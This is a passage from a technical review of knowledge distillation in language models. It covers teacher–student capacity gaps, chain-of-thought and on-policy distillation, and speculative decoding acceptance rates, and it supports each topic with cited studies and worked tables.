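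The identity also gives a rough estimate of the KL divergence in the worked example. A well-calibrated model's entropy is about equal to its loss on real text, so if both models are well calibrated, the KL divergence is roughly the difference between their losses, shown in the "added" column of the table. It rises from about 0.08 nats per token with the weakest teacher that still helps, to 0.58 with the strongest. At 0.58 nats, the student gives the teacher's tokens, on geometric average, a bit more than half the probability that the teacher gives them. The estimate fails for students that beat their teachers, because the difference would be negative.

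Another result suggests that real students don't closely match their teachers. The usual loss is the KL divergence from teacher to student, called forward KL, but a student can also train on reverse KL, which averages over the student's own probabilities. Zucchet and Linderman show that the two objectives have the same best solution when the student can represent the teacher, and that they push the student in the same direction once it is close. When Busbridge and colleagues distilled a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher into a 546-million-parameter student, the student's loss on real text was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. A difference this large should occur only if the student is still far from its teacher.

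### A gap in learning capacity

Busbridge and colleagues describe the capacity gap as a gap in learning capacity, which depends on training as well as size. Their main evidence comes from training teachers of many sizes on different amounts of text and distilling each into the same student. A teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher with long training and a large one with short training produced equally good students if the two teachers had equal losses.

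The best teacher also depends on how much data the student trains on. For the student above, the formula predicts that the best teacher has a loss of about 2.2. If the same student trained on only 4 billion tokens, its best teacher would have a loss of about 1.9. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise interprets the scaling law as showing a gap in learning resources as well as parameters.

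To find a cause, the researchers built two simple, fully controlled settings. The first is a mathematical model, a form of kernel regression, in which the target is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions. The teacher can use the first m of these functions and the student the first n, and each has its own limit on the total size of its weights. Data are unlimited and both models find their best possible solution, so there is no estimation or optimization error.

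Suppose the target uses 100 functions, each with a weight of 1. The squares of the teacher's weights may add up to at most 25, and the student can use 16 functions. (Its own budget is big enough not to matter here.) All the errors in this table are sums of squared differences between weights:

| Functions the teacher can use | Teacher's error | Student's distance from teacher | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
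| 8 | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| 16 | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| 25 | 75 | 9 | 84 |
| 100 | 25 | 21 | 88 |

When the teacher uses up to 16 functions, the student copies it perfectly and benefits from every improvement. At 25, the teacher uses nine functions that the student lacks, which increases the distance between them but doesn't make the student worse. With all 100, the teacher can no longer give every function full weight, so it gives each a weight of 0.5. This solution is much better for the teacher, but the student copies the reduced weights on its 16 functions with no compensating benefit. Busbridge and colleagues prove that the student's error generally follows this pattern, falling until m reaches n, after which it can only stay level or rise.

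In this model, the student's growing distance from the teacher and its worsening error have different causes. If the teacher had no budget, it would keep every weight at 1. The student's error would then stay at 84 however many functions the teacher used, but its distance from the teacher would grow even faster, reaching 84 with all 100 functions. So the distance can grow simply because the student is too small. For the student to get worse at the task, the teacher must also give up something the student could have learned. Large networks may do this to some extent, but here it is an assumption of the model.

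The second setting uses small neural networks with two hidden layers on an artificial task. An input consists of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a pointer to one of them. If the digit at the pointer is 0, the answer is the pointer's own position, which is easy to learn. Otherwise the network has to find another position with the same digit, which is harder. Students with 256 units per layer first improved and then got worse as the teacher became wider. Much smaller students could not learn the task, and large enough students matched their teachers. The rise and fall in student performance appeared only if the task had both an easy and a hard part, in line with the mathematical model.

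The researchers then fixed the teacher's width at 512 units and varied only its training data. Training the teacher on more data eventually harmed the student in the same way. They concluded that the harm comes from how completely the teacher has mastered the problem, and that making the teacher larger is only one way to increase its mastery. The experiment isolates the student's limits less cleanly than the mathematical model does, because a network of width 256 might be able to represent a better solution than the one training found.

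### Unlimited training

Beyer and colleagues found that image classifiers keep benefiting from a good teacher over very long training. But Busbridge and colleagues found that with enough text, a language model trained directly on the text does at least as well as a distilled one, and better unless the teacher suits the student exactly.

One would expect this if a student were limited only by the set of functions it can represent. Distillation changes how the student searches this set, but not the set itself. For the 198-million-parameter student, both formulas give a loss of 2.38 with unlimited tokens if the distilled student has its best teacher. If the teacher is too strong, with a loss of 1.9, the distilled student's loss never falls below 2.44.

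The researchers say they are unsure why their results differ from those of Beyer and colleagues, but they list several differences between the studies. Beyer and colleagues worked on vision, used different architectures, and showed their students the same images many times. Their task also had fewer possible answers, and these were less ambiguous. Repetition seems the most likely reason for the different results. A student that sees each image thousands of times has little more to learn from its label, but it can still learn from the extra information in the teacher's probabilities. A language model that always gets new text needs those probabilities less.

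### The best size for a teacher

Earlier studies of language models had described the gap in terms of size. *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of BERT, an early language model, as teachers. The larger one scored 88.3 on a set of language-understanding tasks and the smaller one 86.7. Switching from the smaller teacher to the larger one lowered a three-layer student's score from 82.5 to 82.0 but raised a six-layer student's score from 84.5 to 85.1.

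Two changes helped the smaller students benefit from a larger teacher. When the researchers gave the three-layer student extra parameters, only some of which it used for each token, its score rose from 82.6 to 83.1 with the larger teacher. A four-layer student also benefited from the larger teacher, without extra parameters, when a mid-sized model served as an intermediate teacher. Both the student's size and the way it is taught can therefore determine whether a better teacher helps.

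Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, proposed that the best teacher for a student of a given size is about 2.5 times as large. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They made each student by removing the least important parts of a teacher, then training what was left on the teacher's probabilities and on real text, weighted equally. A straight line fitted the relationship between student size and best teacher size almost perfectly.

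The fit is less impressive than it looks because the students were fixed fractions of their teachers, and the best results came when about 60% of the teacher had been removed. If that percentage is the same at every size, the points must lie on a line with a slope of 2.5. A larger teacher also has to lose more of its network to produce a student of a given size, so the method mixes the effects of teacher size and pruning. The rule did pass a test on larger models, in which a student with 3 billion parameters scored 22.5 on reading comprehension after distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 18.9 after distillation from a 13-billion-parameter one.

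According to Busbridge and colleagues, this rule is a special case of theirs. If every teacher trains on text in proportion to its size, its size determines its loss, so a rule about the best loss becomes a rule about the best size. But their rule does not reproduce the factor of 2.5. In the worked example, the best teacher has a loss of about 2.2, which takes a little over 2 billion parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, more than ten times the student's size.

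### Tests from 2026

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens. They distilled each into a student with 1.7 billion parameters, which trained on 50 billion tokens. The student learned from both the real text and the teacher, and the researchers chose the best balance between the two for each case. The table compares the student taught by the 8-billion-parameter teacher with the same student trained without a teacher. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, and lower is better.

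| Teacher's training tokens | Teacher's perplexity | Student's gain in perplexity, same kind of text | Gain in perplexity, other text | Gain in accuracy on 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 12.8 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 50 billion | 9.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 80 billion | 8.4 | 4.3% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| 100 billion | 8.1 | 4.2% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
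| 300 billion | 6.8 | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |

The teacher is the same size in every row, so size cannot explain why the gains stop growing. On text like the training data, the reversal is tiny. Between 80 and 300 billion tokens, the teacher's loss fell by 0.21 nats per token, while the student's rose by about 0.003. For a learner that has to predict the teacher, the student's failure to keep improving as the teacher improved matters more than whether the gains reverse.

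Lu and Liu also tested whether a teacher's loss alone determines how good its student is. On text like the training data, it did when the student learned mostly from its teacher. Teachers of all four sizes then fell on a single curve, which agrees with the scaling law. On other kinds of text and on the benchmarks, teachers with the same loss could produce students of different quality, and smaller teachers trained for longer often produced better ones.

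In another method, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token in them. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, used it on mathematics problems with every pairing of five Qwen2.5 models between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest student's best accuracy was 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 37.7% with a 14-billion-parameter teacher. The 14-billion-parameter student improved with each increase in teacher size, from 77.7% to 87.3%. Each figure comes from one run.

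Changing the method can remove such a drop. *SOD* (2026) reports that under ordinary on-policy distillation, a 0.6-billion-parameter student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. When the researchers gave less weight to the steps where the teacher's guidance was unreliable, the larger teacher produced the better student, so at least in this case the student's size did not cause the drop.

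Bao and colleagues also tracked a score comparing the probability the teacher assigned to the student's answers with the probability the student assigned to them. The score rises as the student gets closer to the teacher on the text the student writes. In every run in which the student's accuracy peaked and then fell, the score kept rising, so the student was imitating the teacher more closely while getting worse at math. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how closely students agreed with their teachers and how well they performed.

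### Imperfect teachers

In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino work out mathematically how copying and accuracy can separate. Their model has a true rule, a teacher and a student, all simple networks. The true rule depends on a hidden factor that the teacher cannot represent, and the researchers can make this factor as strong as they like. They measure two errors:

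copying error = ½ × average of (teacher's output − student's output)²

true error = ½ × average of (true output − student's output)²

The student learns only from the teacher, whose outputs don't reflect the missing factor. The factor's strength therefore has no effect on the student's training or its final copying error. Hara and Hino prove that the student's true error nevertheless rises steadily as the factor gets stronger. The rise is larger when the true rule has more units, because the factor pushes them all in the same direction and its effects add up. Training can thus reduce the copying error while leaving most of the true error in place.

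They distinguish this from a student that is too small, whose copying error stays high. Either problem can cause a large true error, so that error alone is not enough to tell whether a better teacher or a better student is needed. If the aim is to predict the teacher, though, only the copying error matters.

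## Small models trained on the written reasoning of large ones

A student can also learn from text its teacher has written, without seeing any of the teacher's probabilities. When the text consists of worked solutions, researchers call the method chain-of-thought distillation. It has three steps:

1. The teacher writes a step-by-step solution to each problem in a training set.
2. The researchers check the final answers and discard the solutions that got them wrong.
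3. The student trains to predict the remaining solutions token by token, as it would any other text.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) gives two reasons why researchers usually train small models on a large model's text rather than its probabilities. Companies often keep their models' probabilities private, and models from different families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't correspond token for token.

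### Why the length of a solution matters

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If it has to give the product of 47 and 36 immediately, it must do all the work in very few steps. If it first writes that 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, each step is easier and it can use the earlier results. A small model may therefore be able to follow a chain of reasoning that it could not compress into a single step, because what a student can represent depends on how long it may run as well as on its size.

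Longer solutions also give the student more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a student makes a fatal mistake at one token in every thousand. It would complete a 576-token solution without one 56% of the time, but a 3,385-token solution only 3% of the time. Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. But as *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, a student that trains only on its teacher's text gets no practice at recovering from its own errors, which can accumulate.

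### Short solutions for small students

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to competition problems from a collection called MATH. In one comparison, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long solutions full of second thoughts and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. In the other, the teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each comparison used only problems that both teachers had solved. The table shows the students' average accuracy on five math tests, in percent:

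| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
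| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, and all the larger ones did better with long solutions. The three smallest students also did better with the smaller teacher. Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents it as an established result.

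The evidence is much stronger for solution length than for teacher size. Two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so a single answer on either can move a student's average by half a point or more. The smallest student's average was 3.5 points lower with the larger teacher, but five problems on the 40-problem test accounted for 2.5 of those points. On the 5,000 test problems from MATH, the difference was only 0.9 points. Long solutions lowered the same student's MATH score by 8.4 points and the 1.5-billion-parameter student's by 10.7, which is too much to attribute to the choice of test problems.

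The gap also depended on how the student had been trained. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had a smaller gap than a general model of the same size, and models without instruction training generally had larger gaps than their instruction-trained versions. Li and colleagues suspect that small students know too little about the subject, in which case more training could narrow the gap without adding parameters.

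One remedy was to mix one long solution with every four short ones. The Qwen student with 3 billion parameters then averaged 45.9%, better than with either kind alone. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same ratio gave 45.8%. Answers averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long solutions, 576 after short ones and 1,249 after the mixture. In one example, a student trained on long solutions kept repeating itself and never finished.

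### Students that were better before training

Li and colleagues compared the trained students only with one another. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiments on the Qwen students with the same data and code, they also tested the students before training and found that training had made them worse in most cases.

A student whose score falls after training had the capacity for its earlier score, so its size cannot explain the decline. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but they found smaller declines when training made fewer updates to the student's weights. This suggests that training moved the weights too far from a good starting point.

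The same effect may explain why mixing helped, because the mixed runs made only a tenth as many updates as the others. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a student on the large teacher's solutions alone, with equally few updates, it did at least as well as one trained on the mixture. But their student had 7 billion parameters, and the original gains were for students with 3 billion.

They also objected to using only problems that both teachers had solved. That restriction makes the solutions themselves easier to compare, but it removes a practical advantage of a stronger teacher, which can supply more correct solutions and cover harder problems.

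For a more realistic test, the researchers chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. The students had 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and learned from all of their teacher's correct solutions. The researchers counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest sizes and that teacher's advantage shrank or reversed as the students grew.

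Training consistently helped on 11 tasks with teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, and eight of these tasks showed a gap. Training helped on ten tasks with teachers that differed in solution length, and only two of these showed a gap. In a further test with Gemma teachers of 9 and 27 billion parameters, one task in five showed a gap.

Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that a much stronger teacher is the better choice if training helps at all. Their conclusion rests mainly on two tasks, completing sequences of brackets and sorting words. On the bracket task, the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 61% of the problems and supplied 90 training solutions, while the smaller teacher solved 32% and supplied 49. A 1.5-billion-parameter student then scored 49% with the larger teacher and 14% with the smaller one. When the researchers used only solutions to the 44 problems that both teachers had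 solved, the student scored 12% with either teacher. The stronger teacher had reduced the student's estimation error by giving it more examples.

Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task. The researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no reliable gap, but none of the four was among the tasks that had shown one. Averaging the published scores over all 15 tasks reduces the noise, and the result looks more like a capacity gap than the task-by-task count suggests:

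| Student | 14-billion teacher, all correct solutions | 72-billion teacher, all correct solutions | 14-billion teacher, shared problems only | 72-billion teacher, shared problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.7% | 45.2% | 44.0% | 39.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 67.2% | 69.6% | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| 3 billion | 74.6% | 76.8% | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| 7 billion | 78.4% | 80.2% | 79.9% | 79.2% |

The smallest student did more than four points better with the smaller teacher in both versions of the experiment. The larger students did about two points better with the larger teacher when they could use all of its correct solutions, but on shared problems the differences were smaller and didn't consistently favor either teacher. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the smaller teacher also had its largest advantage with a 0.5-billion-parameter student, so the two studies' results are more alike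 on this point than their conclusions suggest.

The studies seem to disagree about solution length, perhaps because they used "long" to mean different things. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models trained on long solutions wrote answers almost six times as long as those of models trained on short ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, a 3-billion-parameter student wrote 448 tokens on average after learning from the more verbose teacher and 244 after learning from the other teacher.

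### Teachers trained to suit their students

Another approach is to change how the teacher writes. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, first tried training the teacher to copy its student's probabilities. This helped the student at first but damaged the teacher, whose accuracy on questions about dates fell from 59% to 44% within 80 training steps.

They then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn higher rewards. The teacher earned a higher reward when its answer was correct and when its probabilities were close to the student's at the tokens where the two models had differed most. It lost reward for long-winded steps at points where neither model was uncertain. Another penalty kept it from drifting far from its original behavior. The student then learned from the adapted teacher in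 the usual way.

A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student trained on text averaged 37.4% on four reasoning tests with the original 3-billion-parameter teacher and 41.1% with the adapted one. For a Gemma pair with 1 billion and 270 million parameters, the student's average rose from 23.0% to 25.6%. Adapting the Qwen teacher did not make it worse, as it scored 67.9% before and 69.4% after. On two of the tests, adapting the teacher also worked slightly better than using a mid-sized teacher assistant (40.1% against 39.3%). On MATH, however, training the teacher to copy the student worked better, giving the Qwen student 30.0% against 28.1%.

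Nearly four points of the Qwen student's shortfall therefore depended on how its teacher wrote. The student was still 28 points below the adapted teacher. Lei and colleagues tested only one teacher size for each student, so they could not show whether their method removes the harm a larger teacher can do.

### Students that learn from their own attempts

On-policy distillation, the method Bao and colleagues used, gives the student practice at continuing from its own mistakes, because the teacher's feedback is on text the student has written. In the most common version, the training signal for a token is

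signal = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the training signal is ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61, which makes the token less likely in that context. Averaged over the student's own writing, the signal equals minus the reverse KL divergence. This average reaches its maximum of zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's in every context the student encounters as it writes.

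On-policy distillation is popular because it takes little compute. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a student with 8 billion parameters, already trained on teacher text, scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems. Reinforcement learning raised this score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports a similar reduction in compute, and *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) calls the method the dominant way to pass reasoning from large models to small ones.

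A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four teachers with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. The teacher that was best at math, a 4-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with the same kind of extra training produced the best. The 4-billion-parameter teacher's signal was higher on the student's wrong solutions than on its correct ones, so it steered the student in the wrong direction.

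The teacher's size does not explain this failure. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same student with a different 4-billion-parameter teacher that also had extra reinforcement learning, and this teacher worked better than an ordinary model of that size. It came from a base model, like the student, while the failing teacher came from a model that already had further training. They argue that teacher and student need to reason in similar ways, which they measure by how many of the two models' most likely tokens are the same.

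In another experiment, a student with 1.5 billion parameters learned from a teacher made by training the same model further with reinforcement learning. The student closed over 80% of the accuracy gap with the teacher, and the overlap between the two models' 16 most likely tokens rose from 72% to 91%. A slightly stronger teacher with 7 billion parameters brought no improvement.

Tang and Yang (2026) test capacity more cleanly in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. They invented facts by generating random tables that assign a digit to every pair of digits. The teacher and student had the same architecture and starting weights, but only the teacher then trained on five additional tables. A 4-billion-parameter teacher answered every question about these tables correctly, while its student answered 11% correctly after on-policy distillation.

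Replacing reverse KL with forward KL raised the student's accuracy to 54%, and in a 2-billion-parameter model the same change raised it from 33% to 94%. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text made almost no difference. Tang and Yang explain that reverse KL averages over the student's own probabilities, so a student that gives the right digit almost no probability gets almost no training signal toward it. The students had enough capacity to store the facts, but reverse KL was a poor loss for teaching them.

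On-policy distillation was much better at passing on a skill. The students could already apply known tables one after another, and a teacher taught them to work out separate branches and combine the results. Averaged over four models, the students then solved 79% of problems with branching patterns that neither they nor their teachers had trained on. Students with a teacher that lacked the skill solved less than 1%.

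It is less clear whether students learn to solve problems that were previously beyond them. Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of distillation shrank when they allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports one case on AIME 2025 in which distillation from a 7-billion-parameter teacher raised a student's success rate on a single attempt from 23.4% to 28.5%, but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 76.7% to 70.0%. The teacher solved 93.3% in the same number of attempts. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* reports a gain at 64 attempts on AIME 2024, from 90.0% to 93.3%, but that is a difference of one problem out of 30.

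Long solutions remain difficult even with the teacher's feedback. Li, Zuo and colleagues took student attempts of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and let the teacher finish them. When the attempts were cut after 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. By then the teacher was continuing text it would have been unlikely to write itself, and its feedback becomes less reliable in such contexts.

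### Solving problems and copying the solver

Most of these experiments measure how many problems a student solves after imitation. Accuracy is weaker evidence about realizability than a mismatch in probabilities, because here too it may not reflect how closely the student imitates its teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters scored higher on logic puzzles than its 8-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 64.5%. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate a 7-billion-parameter one that was slightly better at math. The smaller model got worse, losing roughly all its gains from earlier reinforcement learning.

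Suppose a teacher solves every problem of a certain kind, half the time by algebra and half the time by trial and error. A student that uses algebra 99% of the time and always gets the right answer matches the teacher's score, but its KL divergence from the teacher is 1.6 nats at the point where the solution commits to one method. Conversely, a student could match its teacher's probabilities closely at every token and still fail many long problems, because small differences add up.

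In chain-of-thought distillation, the student also sees only part of the teacher's behavior. The teachers in the study by Li, Yue and colleagues normally generated their most likely token at each step, and the researchers kept only correct solutions. Even a student that learned this text perfectly would learn only the teacher's preferred solutions to problems the teacher got right. To predict the teacher, the student would also need to learn how often the teacher uses other methods and what mistakes it makes.

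## How often a small model guesses a large model's next token

Companies that run large language models routinely measure how well a small model predicts a large one, because they use small models to speed up large ones. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced this technique, called speculative decoding. Engineers call the small model the draft and the large one the target.

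### Drafting and checking

A language model normally needs one full run for every token it writes. But a single run can also give the model's probabilities at many positions in a text that already exists. This often takes little extra time, because much of a run goes on moving the model's weights out of memory. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this in four steps:

1. The draft writes a few tokens, say five, one after another.
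2. The target runs once and computes its own probabilities at all five positions and at the one after them.
3. Starting with the first token, the algorithm compares the target's probability for it, p, with the draft's, q. If p is at least as large as q, the algorithm keeps the token. If p is smaller, it keeps the token with probability p/q.
4. At the first rejection, the algorithm discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft had made too unlikely, in proportion to p − q. If it rejects nothing, the target adds a sixth token.

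The resulting text has exactly the same probabilities as text from the target alone, however bad the draft is. The three-token example from the opening section shows why, with the teacher as target and the student as draft:

| Token | Target (p) | Draft (q) | Drafted and kept | Drawn as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
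| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The draft proposes C three times as often as it should, so the algorithm keeps a third of those proposals. It therefore rejects 20% of all proposals and replaces them with A or B, whose draft probabilities were each 0.1 too low.

### The acceptance rate as an overlap

The acceptance rate is the share of drafted tokens that the algorithm keeps. The draft proposes token x with probability q(x), and the algorithm keeps it with probability 1 or p(x)/q(x), whichever is smaller. Adding up over all tokens gives

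acceptance rate = Σ q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = Σ min(p(x), q(x))

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the difference between them. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the same quantity is

acceptance rate = 1 − ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The term after the minus sign is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the example, the acceptance rate is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 and the distance is 0.2.

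No other rule that preserves the target's probabilities could accept more drafted tokens, because the probability that the drafted and final tokens are both x can't exceed the lower of the two models' probabilities for x. The acceptance rate therefore measures how well the draft model predicts the target. The target's randomness doesn't lower the rate, so a perfect copy of the target has a rate of 1.

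Underestimating an unlikely token lowers the acceptance rate less than it raises KL divergence. If the target model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, a draft model that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has an acceptance rate of 0.9 and a KL divergence of 0.04 nats. A draft model that gives them 0.999 and 0.001 has almost the same acceptance rate, but its KL divergence is 0.37 nats because it gives very little probability to a token that the target model picks 10% of the time.

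Many systems instead run at a temperature of 0, where each model always picks its most likely token and the algorithm accepts only an exact match. The acceptance rate then measures how often the two models' top choices agree. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, calculates how small the KL divergence must be to guarantee a match. For the target in the table, the threshold is 0.051 nats. The draft's top choice matches the target's, but its divergence of 0.12 nats is too large to guarantee this. The threshold is never above 0.69 nats, and it approaches zero when the target's two most likely tokens are nearly tied.

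### Acceptance rates of ready-made drafts

Leviathan and colleagues mostly used existing smaller models as drafts, without training them on the target's outputs. The table shows some of their acceptance rates at a temperature of 1:

| Target and task | Draft | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL (11 billion), translation | Word-pair table | 0.19 |
| | T5-small (77 million) | 0.62 |
| | T5-base (250 million) | 0.68 |
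| | T5-large (800 million) | 0.71 |
| LaMDA (137 billion), dialogue | LaMDA (100 million) | 0.57 |
| | LaMDA (2 billion) | 0.71 |
| | LaMDA (8 billion) | 0.74 |

Even a table of which token usually follows which gets nearly a fifth of the translation tokens accepted. The smallest LaMDA draft model has less than a thousandth of its target's parameters and still reaches an acceptance rate of 0.57, while a draft 80 times larger reaches only 0.74. Much of a large model's output is apparently easy to predict, and the rest is hard even for a fairly big draft. Leviathan and colleagues based their method on the observation that hard tasks contain many easy steps.

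Bozorgkhoo and Molybog (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)*, made a broader comparison, with 13 targets and ten drafts. These are some of their results for drafts from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Target | 0.5-billion draft | 1.5-billion draft | 3-billion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
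| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| OPT, 13 billion | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Bozorgkhoo and Molybog conclude that the acceptance rate depends strongly on the quality of the draft model, but only weakly and with no consistent trend on that of the target. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen target, the rate rose from 0.57 with their worst draft, the 125-million-parameter OPT, to 0.71 with their best. Increasing the target's size from 14 to 72 billion parameters hardly changed the rate. In the OPT family, the larger target was easier to predict.

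Their data have several weaknesses. All the text comes from HellaSwag, a single dataset of everyday situations to complete. The researchers converted each target's text into the draft's tokens, which makes comparisons between families less reliable. They also inferred the acceptance rates from the number of tokens accepted per run, using a formula that treats every token as equally hard to guess. The perplexities of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, 9.5 and 10.1, are swapped in a second table.

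### The most efficient size for a draft

A larger draft model gets more of its tokens accepted but takes longer to generate them. With T5-XXL as the target, T5-large had the best acceptance rate on translation but made generation only 1.4 times faster, while T5-small made it 2.6 times faster. Leviathan and colleagues found that a draft model about two orders of magnitude smaller than its target usually worked best.

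Bozorgkhoo and Molybog combined their acceptance rates with a standard formula for how a model's loss depends on its size and data, and calculated that the most efficient draft is about 200 times smaller than its target. This is a rough average, since their figures range from about 110 times smaller for a 13-billion-parameter target to 300 times smaller for a 110-billion-parameter one. They checked the prediction by timing drafts for a single target, OPT-13B, and the smallest OPT draft was the fastest.

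This rule describes the point beyond which improving the predictions takes more computation than it saves. A model 200 times smaller than its target may still predict it poorly, and a larger one might do much better.

### Better targets that are no harder to guess

The weak dependence on the target does not necessarily contradict the finding that a student's KL divergence from its teacher rises as the teacher improves. The students in that experiment had trained on their teachers' probabilities, so their remaining mismatch was what they had failed to copy. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog's drafts had not trained on their targets, so their mismatch also includes every difference in data and training between two separately made models, which can easily hide a trend. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter draft, acceptance differed by 0.12 between the two OPT targets in the table but by less than 0.01 among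 the three Qwen2.5 targets.

KL divergence can also rise without a comparable fall in the acceptance rate. By Pinsker's inequality, the acceptance rate is at least 1 − √(KL/2). In the worked example for distilled language models, the estimated KL divergence rose from 0.08 to 0.58 nats as the teacher improved. This minimum would fall from 0.80 to 0.46, but the actual rate could be higher and need not fall nearly as much.

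There may even be a trend in the expected direction. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog fitted the formula

acceptance rate = 0.642 − 0.0067 × draft's perplexity + 0.0130 × target's perplexity

According to this formula, better targets (those with lower perplexity) are harder to predict. The difference is 0.08 between the best and worst targets and 0.12 between the best and worst drafts. But the formula explains only 60% of the variation, and OPT-13B, the target with the highest perplexity, was harder to predict than most. The data are too mixed to show whether better targets are harder to predict.

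### How errors compound

The draft's predictions are useful only up to the first rejection. If every token has the same independent chance of acceptance, the chance of n acceptances in a row is the acceptance rate to the power of n. At a rate of 0.71 per token, the chance of 20 in a row is about 0.1%.

| Acceptance rate per token | 5 in a row | 20 in a row | 100 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 18% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
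| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A draft has to be nearly perfect on each token before it can predict even a paragraph this way.

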